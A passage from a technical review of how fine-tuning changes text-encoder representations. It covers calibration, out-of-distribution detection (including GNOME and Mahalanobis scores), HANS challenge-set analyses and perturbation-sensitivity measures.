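- Joint training makes the model keep predicting hidden words while it learns the task. One version uses text from the task. The other uses Wikipedia text and also trains the model to match the pre-trained model's word probabilities.

The table gives the resulting ECE in percentage points. In each pair of columns, the first dataset is the model's training data and the second is out of domain. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples and isn't designed to preserve pre-trained features, is included for comparison with figures from an earlier paper.

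| Method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 9.84 | 3.25 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.46 | 8.02 | 4.20 | 5.76 |
| Pre-trained weight decay | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 8.01 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
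| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
| Joint training, task text | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 6.49 | 0.91 | 7.64 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia text | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |
| Mixup | 1.28 | 1.37 | 2.18 | 3.96 | 1.12 | 1.86 |

The results mostly support the hypothesis. Every feature-preserving method reduced the ECE on MNLI and TwitterPPDB, and all but adapters reduced it on HellaSWAG. Joint training with Wikipedia text reduced the ECE on TwitterPPDB from 10.09 to 1.27 without lowering accuracy there. Giving more weight to the word-prediction task brought the vectors closer, in Euclidean distance, to their pre-trained positions as the ECE fell, but too much weight harmed accuracy.

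But the methods also differ in ways other than how much they preserve. Joint training includes a small penalty on the length of the sentence vector, and shorter vectors usually mean lower confidence. The researchers chose joint training's settings using out-of-domain validation data, but chose the learning rates for adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning by in-domain accuracy. LoRA also fitted the task less well (88.5% accuracy on QQP, compared with 91.3% for ordinary fine-tuning), which may partly explain its lower confidence. Mixup did well out of domain even though it isn't designed to preserve anything, so forgetting is probably not the whole explanation.

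After either version of joint training, Wikipedia passages were easy to distinguish from the other text in plots of the vectors, but the version trained only on task text was still more confident about them than the version that also trained on WikiText-103. The same difference appeared on passages from books that neither version had seen during fine-tuning, so familiarity with WikiText-103 doesn't fully explain it. Separating unfamiliar text from familiar text therefore isn't enough to lower the confidence, because the unfamiliar vectors also have to lie near a decision boundary.

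### Why fine-tuning hides background shift

The merging of domains should affect detection differently depending on how the OOD text differs from the training text. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this with RoBERTa in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. For background shift, they paired datasets for the same task: SST-2 with IMDB for sentiment, and tweets with Wikipedia comments for toxicity. For semantic shift, they withheld some classes from four datasets of news and of requests to dialogue systems, and used text from those classes as OOD text.

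Their main score was the Mahalanobis distance from a text's vector *z* to the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training vectors, so a displacement counts for less in directions where those vectors vary a lot. The researchers computed the score once from pre-trained vectors and once from fine-tuned ones.

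Replacing pre-trained vectors with fine-tuned ones lowered the score's AUROC from 93.3% to 72.3% for background shift, but raised it from 74.2% to 88.5% for semantic shift. The improvement makes sense, because training to separate the known classes can also separate unknown classes from them. The model's own confidence had an AUROC of only 65.5% for background shift.

The loss on background shift was largest when SST-2 was the training data. A threshold that accepted 95% of SST-2 sentences also accepted 0.01% of IMDB reviews with the pre-trained vectors and 91.3% with the fine-tuned vectors. The two datasets are easy to tell apart by length, since SST-2 sentences average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews average 230. When the training data was tweets, fine-tuning raised the share of Wikipedia comments accepted from 44.4% to 88.5%.

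To find out why, Chen and colleagues saved the SST-2 model at several points during fine-tuning and trained probes on its sentence vectors. One probe predicted sentence length, and another predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As the model got better at classifying sentiment, both probes got worse, and so did the detection of IMDB reviews. The word-swap result also makes it more plausible that a sentiment model gives ordinary and shuffled sentences similar vectors, but it doesn't prove this, because the vectors may still contain word-order information that is harder to extract.

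Three changes occurring together don't establish a cause, so the researchers also tested methods that protect the pre-trained features. These methods helped only a little with background shift. The best one, which trains the head alone before fine-tuning the whole model, reduced the average share of OOD texts mistaken for in-distribution from 81.0% to 60.3%. That is still about twice the 29.9% for pre-trained vectors, and the method made detection of semantic shift worse. RecAdam, the optimiser on which He and colleagues based their pre-trained weight decay, reduced the share only to 78.4%. Keeping the weights near their original values can therefore improve calibration on one set of tasks but do little for detection on another.

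Losing background features is not always a fault. A model fine-tuned on SST-2 can classify IMDB reviews with 92.0% accuracy, probably partly because it ignores their length. Chen and colleagues would still reject such inputs, because accuracy often falls under background shift and mistakes can be serious.

### Combining both sets of vectors

Chen and colleagues' solution, GNOME, uses both models. It computes one distance from the pre-trained vectors and another from the fine-tuned vectors, puts them on a common scale, and averages them:

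$$\mathrm{GNOME}(x)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{MD}_{\mathrm{pre}}-\mu_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}}+\frac{\mathrm{MD}_{\mathrm{ft}}-\mu_{\mathrm{ft}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ft}}}\right)$$

The means μ and standard deviations σ are calculated from the distances of in-distribution validation texts. The paper puts a minus sign in front of the score, so that higher scores mean more familiar texts. Without the minus sign, suppose a long film review is 6 standard deviations further away than usual in the pre-trained space but at a typical distance in the fine-tuned one, giving it a score of 3. A text from an unknown class might have the opposite pattern and also score 3. Familiar texts average 0.

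The table gives the percentage of OOD texts that each score lets through when it accepts 95% of in-distribution texts. Lower is better, and random guessing would let through 95%.

| Encoder | Type of shift | Pre-trained vectors | Fine-tuned vectors | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Background | 29.9 | 81.0 | 36.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | Semantic | 70.7 | 33.9 | 36.1 |
| BERT-base | Background | 60.6 | 85.1 | 65.4 |
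| BERT-base | Semantic | 75.0 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | Background | 58.7 | 83.3 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | Semantic | 83.6 | 34.6 | 35.8 |

The trade-off appears in all three encoders, and GNOME usually performs close to the better of the two distances. It requires an extra run of the pre-trained model, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Combining the distances from two fine-tuned RoBERTa-base models let through 56.1% of out-of-distribution sentences on average over both types of shift, compared with 36.5% for GNOME.

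GNOME also did better than either distance when the OOD texts came from different tasks and both kinds of shift occurred together. On average it failed to flag 13.0% of them, compared with 17.9% for the pre-trained distance and 32.3% for the fine-tuned one. However, the score only measures how unfamiliar a text is and does not change the classifier's confidence.

### How the layout can survive while domains merge

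The preserved layout that Zhou and Srikumar report is compatible with the merged domains that He and colleagues report, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose three film reviews have vectors at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three encyclopaedia passages have vectors at (10, 0), (11, 0) and (10, 1). If fine-tuning moves only the passages' vectors, each 10 units to the left, all distances within each group stay the same, so the layout of each group is perfectly preserved. But the two groups now have identical vectors, so no score computed from these vectors can distinguish them.

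Merchant and colleagues used cosines instead of distances, but the same argument applies. Rotating all of one group's vectors together can move the group onto another without changing the cosines within it. Their result shows that Wikipedia tokens kept their relations to one another, but not whether they moved closer to text from the task.

The studies also measured different vectors. Merchant and colleagues found that the word vectors of a model fine-tuned on MNLI still encoded most grammatical information; scores on eight probing tasks fell by at most 2.2 points. Chen and colleagues probed a sentiment model's sentence vector. Information about word order could disappear from the sentence vector, the only one the head uses, but remain in the word vectors.

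He and colleagues' evidence that the domains merged comes mostly from t-SNE plots. This method places high-dimensional vectors on a page so that near neighbours stay near each other. It doesn't reliably preserve the distances between groups or their relative sizes, and its settings can change the picture considerably. Groups that overlap on the page may still be separable in 768 dimensions. They also report Euclidean distances, but these help only a little because they measure how far vectors moved from their original positions, not whether the domains overlap.

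Chen and colleagues published similar plots, but they computed their detection scores from all the dimensions. The loss of separation between SST-2 and IMDB is therefore not caused by the plotting method, which makes the merging in the paraphrase model more believable too. The preposition results suggest that encoders lose such separation because the training task does not reward telling the two kinds of text apart.

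### Larger models and low-rank fine-tuning

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four generative models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, for sentiment, question answering and translation. They applied each model's output layer to the vectors from earlier layers to test how well the task could already be solved at each layer. Fine-tuning mostly changed the results in later layers, much as in BERT. Attention patterns, which determine how information passes between tokens, changed far less in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

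The amount of change also depends on the task and on how restricted the update is. *SliceFine* (2025) compared vectors before and after fine-tuning using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same geometry apart from rotation and overall scale. For the paraphrase datasets QQP and MRPC, CKA stayed high even as the rank of the update (the number of independent directions it can use) increased. For SST-2 and the grammar dataset CoLA, CKA fell in the upper layers as the rank increased. QQP is also the dataset on which He and colleagues saw domains merge. Their fine-tuning was less restricted, but even without that difference, high CKA on the task's own text would be compatible with merging.

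Experiments with LoRA disagree about whether it builds on existing geometry or adds something new:

- *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that LoRA sharpened circular patterns that the base model already used to represent numbers. The fit of the relevant patterns to an ideal circle, measured by $R^2$, improved by 0.23 on average in one layer, compared with about 0.04 for the others.
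- Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, broke the changes made by LoRA into features with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a vector as a combination of a few learned directions. These features aligned only weakly with those of the pre-trained model.

The two results may concern different parts of the change, since an update can strengthen an old pattern and introduce new directions at the same time. A limited rank seems to restrict the total change. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) gives this as the reason LoRA produced smaller shifts in the paper's measure of bias than full fine-tuning did.

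Merchant and colleagues' finding that vectors for unfamiliar text change less may not hold for all training after pre-training. *PRISM* (2026) studied mid-training, a stage between pre-training and task-specific training, and compared how three models' vectors for Wikipedia, web text and mathematics problems changed. The vectors that changed most were those for mathematics problems in Granite 3.3 and those for web text in Llama 3.1.

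LoRA doesn't remove overconfidence in larger models either. *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, when fine-tuned with LoRA, became overconfident under domain shift on predictions with confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. This result calls for some caution because LoRA was a baseline for the paper's own method. It is still compatible with He and colleagues' figures, since LoRA can be better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning and remain overconfident.

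*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) raises the possibility that a model's prior knowledge can lead to poor calibration during fine-tuning. If so, preserving more of the pre-trained model would not always make its confidence more accurate.

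## Where unfamiliar sentences fall relative to the decision boundary

An unfamiliar sentence gets low confidence only if its vector lands near a decision boundary. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked at where such vectors land in natural language inference (NLI) models. They fine-tuned the base versions of DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, with five runs each, and extracted the [CLS] vectors of sentence pairs from several challenge sets, which other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in such models:

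- HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, contains pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. In half of them the premise entails the hypothesis ("The lawyer was advised by the actor", "The actor advised the lawyer"). In the other half it doesn't ("The doctors visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctors").
- The numerical set from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) contains pairs about quantities, such as Tim having 350 pounds of cement and Tim having less than 750 pounds.
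- Three other sets from the same paper add an empty phrase to ordinary MNLI pairs. The word-overlap set adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, the negation set adds "and false is not true" to it, and the length set adds "and true is true" five times to the premise.
- SICK contains about 10,000 pairs of short sentences, mostly about everyday scenes.

### Most of HANS in the entailment region

Delbari and Pilehvar plotted the vectors of 30,000 MNLI training pairs and the 30,000 HANS pairs together. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions accounted for about 77% of the variance, and no other direction accounted for more than 2%. In these three dimensions, the MNLI pairs formed something like a three-petaled flower, with one petal for each label. Most HANS pairs lay in or just below the entailment petal, whether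 or not the premise entailed the hypothesis.

The models' answers are consistent with this. BERT was right on 97.7% of the entailed HANS pairs but only 32.4% of the non-entailed pairs. DistilBERT was right on 97.3% and 9.6%, respectively, and RoBERTa on 98.7% and 50.1%.

Within the entailment region, however, the two kinds of HANS pair lay in visibly different places. To measure this in all 768 dimensions, Delbari and Pilehvar froze the encoder and trained a new linear classifier on the [CLS] vectors, using the challenge set's own labels. As a control, they did the same with shuffled labels. These are the accuracies for BERT, in percent:

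| Test set | Model's own head | New linear boundary | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation | 84.4 | 82.4 | 48.0 |
| Length | 82.3 | 80.3 | 47.7 |
| Word overlap | 59.0 | 80.9 | 48.0 |
| Negation | 56.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 |
| SICK | 56.4 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| Numerical | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |

The control figures are oddly high. On new examples, a classifier trained on shuffled labels should score 50% on HANS and 33% on the numerical set, which has three equally common labels. But a linear classifier with 768 inputs can partly memorise random labels. By a rough calculation, if tested on its own training examples, it would get about 56% right on 30,000 two-class examples and about 51% on the numerical set's 7,596. Delbari and Pilehvar therefore probably tested the control on its training examples. The results with true labels look more like held-out accuracies,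 since on MNLI the new boundary does slightly worse than the model's own head. If so, the proper baselines are lower than those in the table, and the new boundaries beat them by a wider margin.

### Right vectors, wrong boundary

Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder has learned enough to classify the HANS sentences, but the classification head puts its decision boundaries in the wrong place. Fine-tuning only penalises mistakes on MNLI pairs, so the boundaries may be wrong for vectors in other regions. HANS and MNLI vectors already occupied different regions in pre-trained BERT.

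Suppose a two-class head classifies one-dimensional vectors with a boundary at 0, and the entailed pairs are at 3 and the others at −3. If some feature of a challenge set adds 5 to every vector, the two groups move to 8 and 2. The head now labels everything as entailment, but a boundary at 5 would still separate the groups.

Two further results support this reading. Delbari and Pilehvar compared two BERT models that differed only in their random seed. One was 67.6% accurate on HANS and the other 52.8%, but new linear boundaries separated the classes about equally well in both, at 95.5% and 95.0%. They attribute the accuracy gap to the head, which starts from random weights. This is plausible, but training updates the encoder and the head together, so the two encoders may also have arranged their vectors differently. Separability on HANS also rose as they fine-tuned BERT on larger shares of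 MNLI, from 5% to 100%, which suggests that learning the task helped.

They then tested the usual explanation for the failures on HANS, that MNLI teaches models to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. They sorted the MNLI training pairs into 100 bins by the percentage of overlapping words and removed examples until every bin had equal numbers of each label. This cut the training set from about 392,000 pairs to 235,000.

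| BERT trained on | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 84.7 | 97.7 | 32.4 | 65.0 |
| Balanced MNLI | 81.6 | 79.1 | 48.8 | 63.9 |

Because overall accuracy on HANS did not improve, Delbari and Pilehvar argue that the overlap bias can't be the main cause. But balancing did reduce the bias, since the share of HANS pairs that BERT labelled as entailment fell from about 83% to 65%. The model just didn't get better at telling when that label was correct. The smaller training set may have contributed to this, as Delbari and Pilehvar also show that less training data lowers separability.

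There is separate evidence that word overlap isn't the only cause of errors on HANS. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned on MNLI got 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, compared with 93.6% of non-entailed MNLI pairs with high word overlap. HANS also uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice and adverbs like "probably".

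### Separating classes or separating templates

The new boundaries need labelled examples from the challenge set, which seriously weakens the argument about HANS and the numerical set. McCoy and colleagues generated HANS by producing 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates, and all the pairs from one template have the same label, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising the template.

A hyperplane in 768 dimensions can separate up to 769 points under any assignment of two labels, as long as the points are in general position. If each template's pairs formed a tight cluster, a linear boundary could therefore fit any of the roughly one billion ways of assigning two labels to 30 templates, including ones unrelated to entailment. Shuffling the labels of individual pairs doesn't test for this, because it also breaks the link between template and label. A better control would give all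 1,000 pairs from a template the same random label. If a linear boundary still reached 95% accuracy, the original result would be weak evidence that the model represents entailment.

Recognising a template isn't always trivial, though. HANS contains both entailed and non-entailed passives, and the new boundary can separate them only if the vector at least reflects whether the person who acts in the premise also acts in the hypothesis. So the encoder probably keeps some information about who did what to whom, even if the boundary uses it only to identify templates.

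Another good test would be to fit the boundary on some templates and test it on others. McCoy and colleagues did something similar with whole models, adding HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data but withholding some templates for testing. BERT did well on withheld sentences that begin with an adverb but got 0% of withheld entailed passives right. The training data still contained non-entailed passives, so BERT may have learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". They retrained the encoder, so the result doesn't show how a new boundary on frozen vectors would perform, but it does show that success on familiar templates need not carry over to new ones.

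The numerical set has a similar flaw. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found that three rules label 82% of it correctly without reading a single number:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment".

The second rule gets Tim's cement wrong, since 350 pounds is less than 750, but it is right for 2,532 of the 2,664 pairs it applies to. A boundary with 97.4% accuracy must use something beyond these rules, possibly a comparison of the numbers or another regularity in how the set was generated.

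Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, give a reason to doubt that the model has learned arithmetic. They fine-tuned an MNLI-trained BERT on templated pairs with numbers from 30 to 49. It did much better on new pairs in that range than on pairs with numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, where its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples. They suspect that it mostly memorised pairs of numbers, which a test confined to the original range would have missed. By contrast, when BERT learned in the same paper that "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" are equivalent, this transferred well to verbs it hadn't seen in this construction.

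The best evidence for "right vectors, wrong boundary" comes from two of the less striking rows of the table, the word-overlap and negation sets. Each set adds the same empty phrase to the end of every hypothesis in ordinary MNLI pairs, so the phrase can't reveal the label. The phrase lowered BERT's accuracy from about 84% to 59% on the word-overlap set and 56% on the negation set, but new boundaries raised it to 81% and 80%. Adding the phrase must therefore have moved many vectors across the old boundary while leaving the classes nearly as separable as before. Because the phrase doesn't change the hypothesis's meaning, these results also bear directly on how meaning-preserving edits affect a sentence's representation. SICK provides some support too, because its pairs are more varied than those of HANS.

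The pattern doesn't hold for every task. Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT on the Quora paraphrase questions and tested it on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning. A new boundary reached only 61.4%, compared with 57.2% with shuffled labels. Moving the boundary wouldn't help there because the vectors of paraphrases and non-paraphrases are mixed together.

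### What the positions imply about confidence

Delbari and Pilehvar report accuracies and positions but not confidences, which can't be inferred from separability. In the one-dimensional example, moving every vector by 5 put the misclassified group at 2, where the head's confidence is 0.88 if a unit of distance equals a unit of score difference. Moving them by only 3.5 would put that group at 0.5, where the confidence is 0.62. In both cases, the head is 50% accurate and a new boundary separates the groups perfectly.

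The plots don't settle it either, because principal components show where vectors vary most, which need not be along the normals of the boundaries.

McCoy and colleagues mention that their models almost always gave one label more than 50% probability. The models were also less than 10% accurate on most kinds of non-entailed pair, but this doesn't show that they were overconfident, because one can't judge calibration on examples selected by their correct label. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 70% on every pair in a set, and 70% of the pairs are entailed. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, yet on the non-entailed pairs alone it is always wrong with 70% confidence. On all of HANS, Delbari and Pilehvar's BERT was 65% accurate. At that accuracy, an average confidence known only to exceed 50% or so is compatible with overconfidence, underconfidence or neither.

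*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) measured confidence in a different kind of model, fast decision models, using 300 HANS pairs, half of them entailed. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, was 66.3% accurate with an average confidence of 87.6%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.213 on HANS but only 0.037 on ordinary NLI pairs. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same family was 93.3% accurate on HANS, with an ECE of 0.030. The smallest model's accuracy is close to BERT's, so BERT may well be overconfident on HANS too, but its confidence needs to be measured directly.

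If the vectors all shifted in the same way, a stricter threshold for "entailment" would catch many errors without new vectors or a new head. In the example, the correctly labelled group ends up at 8 and the misclassified one at 2, so the errors have lower confidence than the correct answers, even though both are high. Delbari and Pilehvar cite earlier work in which changing the threshold for HANS considerably affected BERT's accuracy, which fits this explanation. A stricter threshold would fail if the new boundary had to point in a different direction, because the old score would then no longer rank the pairs correctly.

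### How quickly the output changes around a sentence

Another approach asks how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry matters*, use the Fisher information matrix for this. For an input vector *x* and the probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ of the labels, it is

$$G(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)^{\top}$$

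The gradient $\nabla_x \log p$ measures how the log-probability of a label changes as each number in *x* changes. Adding a small vector η to *x* produces a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities change, of approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^{\top}G\eta$. Among vectors of a given length, the one that changes the output most points along the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. Datta and colleagues use this eigenvalue to score how fragile a prediction is.

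With two classes the formula simplifies. If *p* is the confidence and *s* the score difference, then

$$\lambda_{\max}=p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla_x s\rVert^2$$

The first factor depends only on confidence:

| Confidence | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

The second factor measures how steeply the score difference changes. In the input space of a linear last layer, this factor is the squared length of the normal to the decision boundary. That length is the same for every sentence, so $\lambda_{\max}$ gives no information beyond the confidence. When $\lambda_{\max}$ is computed with respect to the network's input, the factor also depends on how strongly the earlier layers turn small changes in the text into movement along the normal, so two sentences with a confidence of 0.98 can have very different eigenvalues.

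Datta and colleagues' examples are film reviews from IMDB. In one with an eigenvalue of 5.25, replacing either "favorite" with "preferred" or Kirsten Dunst's name with another performer's changed a convolutional network's classification from positive to negative. In another, with an eigenvalue of 0.0008, the reviewer called a film one of the "worst" ever, with an "incomprehensible" plot "poorly" presented. The network still classified this review as negative after Datta and colleagues changed those words to "best", "comprehensible" and "brilliantly" and made several similar changes. Reviews whose classification changed easily tended to mix praise and criticism.

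A low eigenvalue means that a prediction is stable, but the second review shows that this stability isn't always warranted. After the edits, the review praises the film in some places and still calls it a "turkey" in others, so the network arguably should have become less certain. Shuffled sentences pose the same problem for methods that treat stability as a sign of reliability.

A quantitative test used 1,000 Yelp reviews, repeatedly replacing about 10% of the words with near neighbours among GloVe vectors. The correlation between the eigenvalue and the share of replacements that changed the prediction was 0.30 for a convolutional network and 0.38 for both FastText, a simple word-averaging model, and an LSTM, a recurrent network. The eigenvalue therefore accounts for only 9% to 14% of the variation in that share. It also correlated negatively (−0.36 to −0.41) with the size of the smallest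 shift along the top eigenvector that changed the prediction. Under word replacement, accuracy stayed as high as 90% for reviews with the lowest eigenvalues but fell below 20% for those with the highest.

Some of this may reflect only the model's confidence. Because $p(1-p)$ is largest near a tie, reviews with high eigenvalues will often be ones the model was unsure about. Yu and colleagues found that small margins alone identify most of the answers that typos make wrong. Datta and colleagues do not compare the eigenvalue with plain confidence, so it is unclear how much the steepness adds. They leave the link with distance from the decision boundary to future work. For BERT they give only individual examples, because computing the eigenvalues took a lot of computation. One review with an eigenvalue of 0.78 changed label after a single substitution, while one with 0.55 stayed positive after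 "love" became "hate" and "excellent" became "terrible". Two values this close together are weak evidence that the eigenvalue separates fragile from stable predictions in BERT.

They also compared eigenvalues before and after people edited reviews to change the verdict. For both BERT and the convolutional network, the average difference was close to zero. That would happen if many of the edits moved a vector across the boundary to a similar distance on the other side, since $p(1-p)$ is the same for both classes. But large changes in opposite directions could also average out to nearly zero.

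### Curved paths in vision transformers

All of this assumes that vectors further from the boundary get higher confidence. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) report in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* that this trend fails for transformers that classify images. They compared two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, with two convolutional networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The transformers were underconfident and the convolutional networks overconfident, yet it took larger changes to an image to alter the transformers' predictions, which suggests that their vectors lay further from the boundaries.

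Kim and colleagues changed each image in 50 equal steps along a fixed direction, chosen to increase the model's error, and followed the vector that enters the last layer. This vector moved in nearly a straight line in the convolutional networks, but in the transformers it often turned sharply during the first few steps before moving straight. They also measured the straight-line distance from each original vector to the point where its path crossed the decision boundary. In the transformers, these distances fell into a short group and a long group, with the long ones belonging mainly to images with strongly curved paths, and distance did not rise steadily with confidence.

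This doesn't contradict the exact relation between boundary distance and confidence for a linear last layer, because Kim and colleagues measured a different distance. The relation uses the shortest distance to the boundary, along the normal. The crossing point on a curved path can be much further away. Take a two-class head with a normal of length 1:

| | Boundary distance | Confidence | Sideways movement before crossing | Distance to the crossing point |
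|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved path | 2 | 0.881 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Straight path | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 4 |

The less confident vector is closer to the boundary but has the longer measured distance. Kim and colleagues' follow-up supports this explanation. After they added a little random noise to an image and chose a new direction, the path was straighter and usually reached a boundary much sooner, which means the original path had missed a nearby boundary.

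With 1,000 classes, the bounds on confidence are also very loose. If all the normals have length 1, a vector 4 units from the nearest boundary can have any confidence from about 0.05 to 0.98.

The finding matters more for perturbation experiments, because if edits to a sentence also move its vector along a curve, the number of typos or word swaps needed to change a label is a poor measure of boundary distance. The effect of a small edit may also be a poor predictor of the effect of a larger one. Kim and colleagues found that self-attention, GELU and layer norm cause most of the curvature, and BERT has all three. A convolutional network with GELU and layer norm also behaved like the transformers. But Kim and colleagues tested only images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts, whereas an edit to a sentence replaces whole tokens. A limited search found no version of the experiment for text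 classifiers.

Their explanation for underconfidence may not apply to text either. The RoBERTa models that Gupta and colleagues tested have the same components but were overconfident on every dataset. Even among image transformers, one model became overconfident when it learned from the outputs of a convolutional network, although its design had hardly changed. Evidently, both training and architecture affect calibration. For a text classifier, researchers can avoid the problem of curved paths by computing boundary distance directly from the last layer's weights. Some work on generated text uses this distance as a score.

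## Using distance to detect unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Boundary distance measures how close a vector is to a tie between classes, but not whether any training vectors lie nearby. The distance from a new vector to the vectors of the training texts could measure this. Researchers usually test how well such distances detect unfamiliar inputs. They mix texts from the fine-tuning source with texts from elsewhere, score each text, and use AUROC to measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

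### Four scores

The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability. This is just the model's confidence, with low values counting as a sign of OOD text. The other common scores compare the sentence vector with stored vectors from in-distribution texts:

- The cosine score is the cosine distance to the nearest stored vector.
- The *k*-nearest-neighbour score (kNN) is the straight-line distance to the *k*-th nearest stored vector, usually after scaling every vector to length one.
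- The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to how much the training vectors vary in each direction.

With *k* = 1, kNN and the cosine score rank texts in the same order if the vectors have length one, because the squared straight-line distance between two such vectors is twice their cosine distance. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that *k* = 1 worked best in their experiments.

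GNOME combines two Mahalanobis scores of this kind. The example below takes the square root of its formula, which doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose the two class scores from a classification head differ by twice the vector's first number, so the boundary between the classes is the vertical axis. The class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Within each class, the first number has a standard deviation of 1, the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the first class to a vector $(z_1, z_2)$ is then $(z_1-2)^2 + z_2^2/0.25$. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table measures every distance from the class average (2, 0) instead of the nearest training vector.

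| Vector | Confidence | Cosine distance | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.731 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (5, 0) | 0.99995 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 3) | 0.982 | 0.445 | 3 | 6 |

The vector (2, 3) differs from the class average only along the boundary, so it gets the same confidence. All three distances reflect the difference. The Mahalanobis distance is twice as large as for (5, 0), because training vectors vary less along the boundary. The vector (5, 0) gets higher confidence than the class average even though it is farther from the training data, and the cosine distance doesn't reflect this because both vectors point in the same direction. The vector (0.5, 0) is not unusual by any of the three distances, but the model's confidence is fairly low. Because distance and confidence provide different information, neither can replace the other.

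The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its average. If a class consists of two equally sized, tight clusters at (2, 2) and (2, −2), a vector at (2, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no training vector is near it. A nearest-neighbour distance would show that the vector is far from the training data.

### Confidence and background shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* explains why even a perfect classifier's confidence can't reveal a pure background shift. If a text's background features $\phi_b$ are independent of both its semantic features $\phi_s$ and its label *y*, then by Bayes' rule

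$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(\phi_b)\,p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background factor is the same for every class, so it cancels out when the class probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Background features only move the text's vector along the boundary. The probability of the text itself, $p(x)$, still contains the background factor, so a density score, which estimates $p(x)$, can detect the shift.

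To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small generative model, on in-distribution text and scored new texts by perplexity, which is low when the model gives each successive token a high probability. They compared this with the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier. These are some of the AUROCs, in percent:

| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Main shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
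| SST-2 | IMDB | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| RTE | SNLI | Background | 81.2 | 45.1 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| Five news topics | 36 other topics | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four encyclopaedia categories | Ten others | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence did better on both semantic shifts. The evidence on semantic shift is limited because it comes from only two pairs of datasets.

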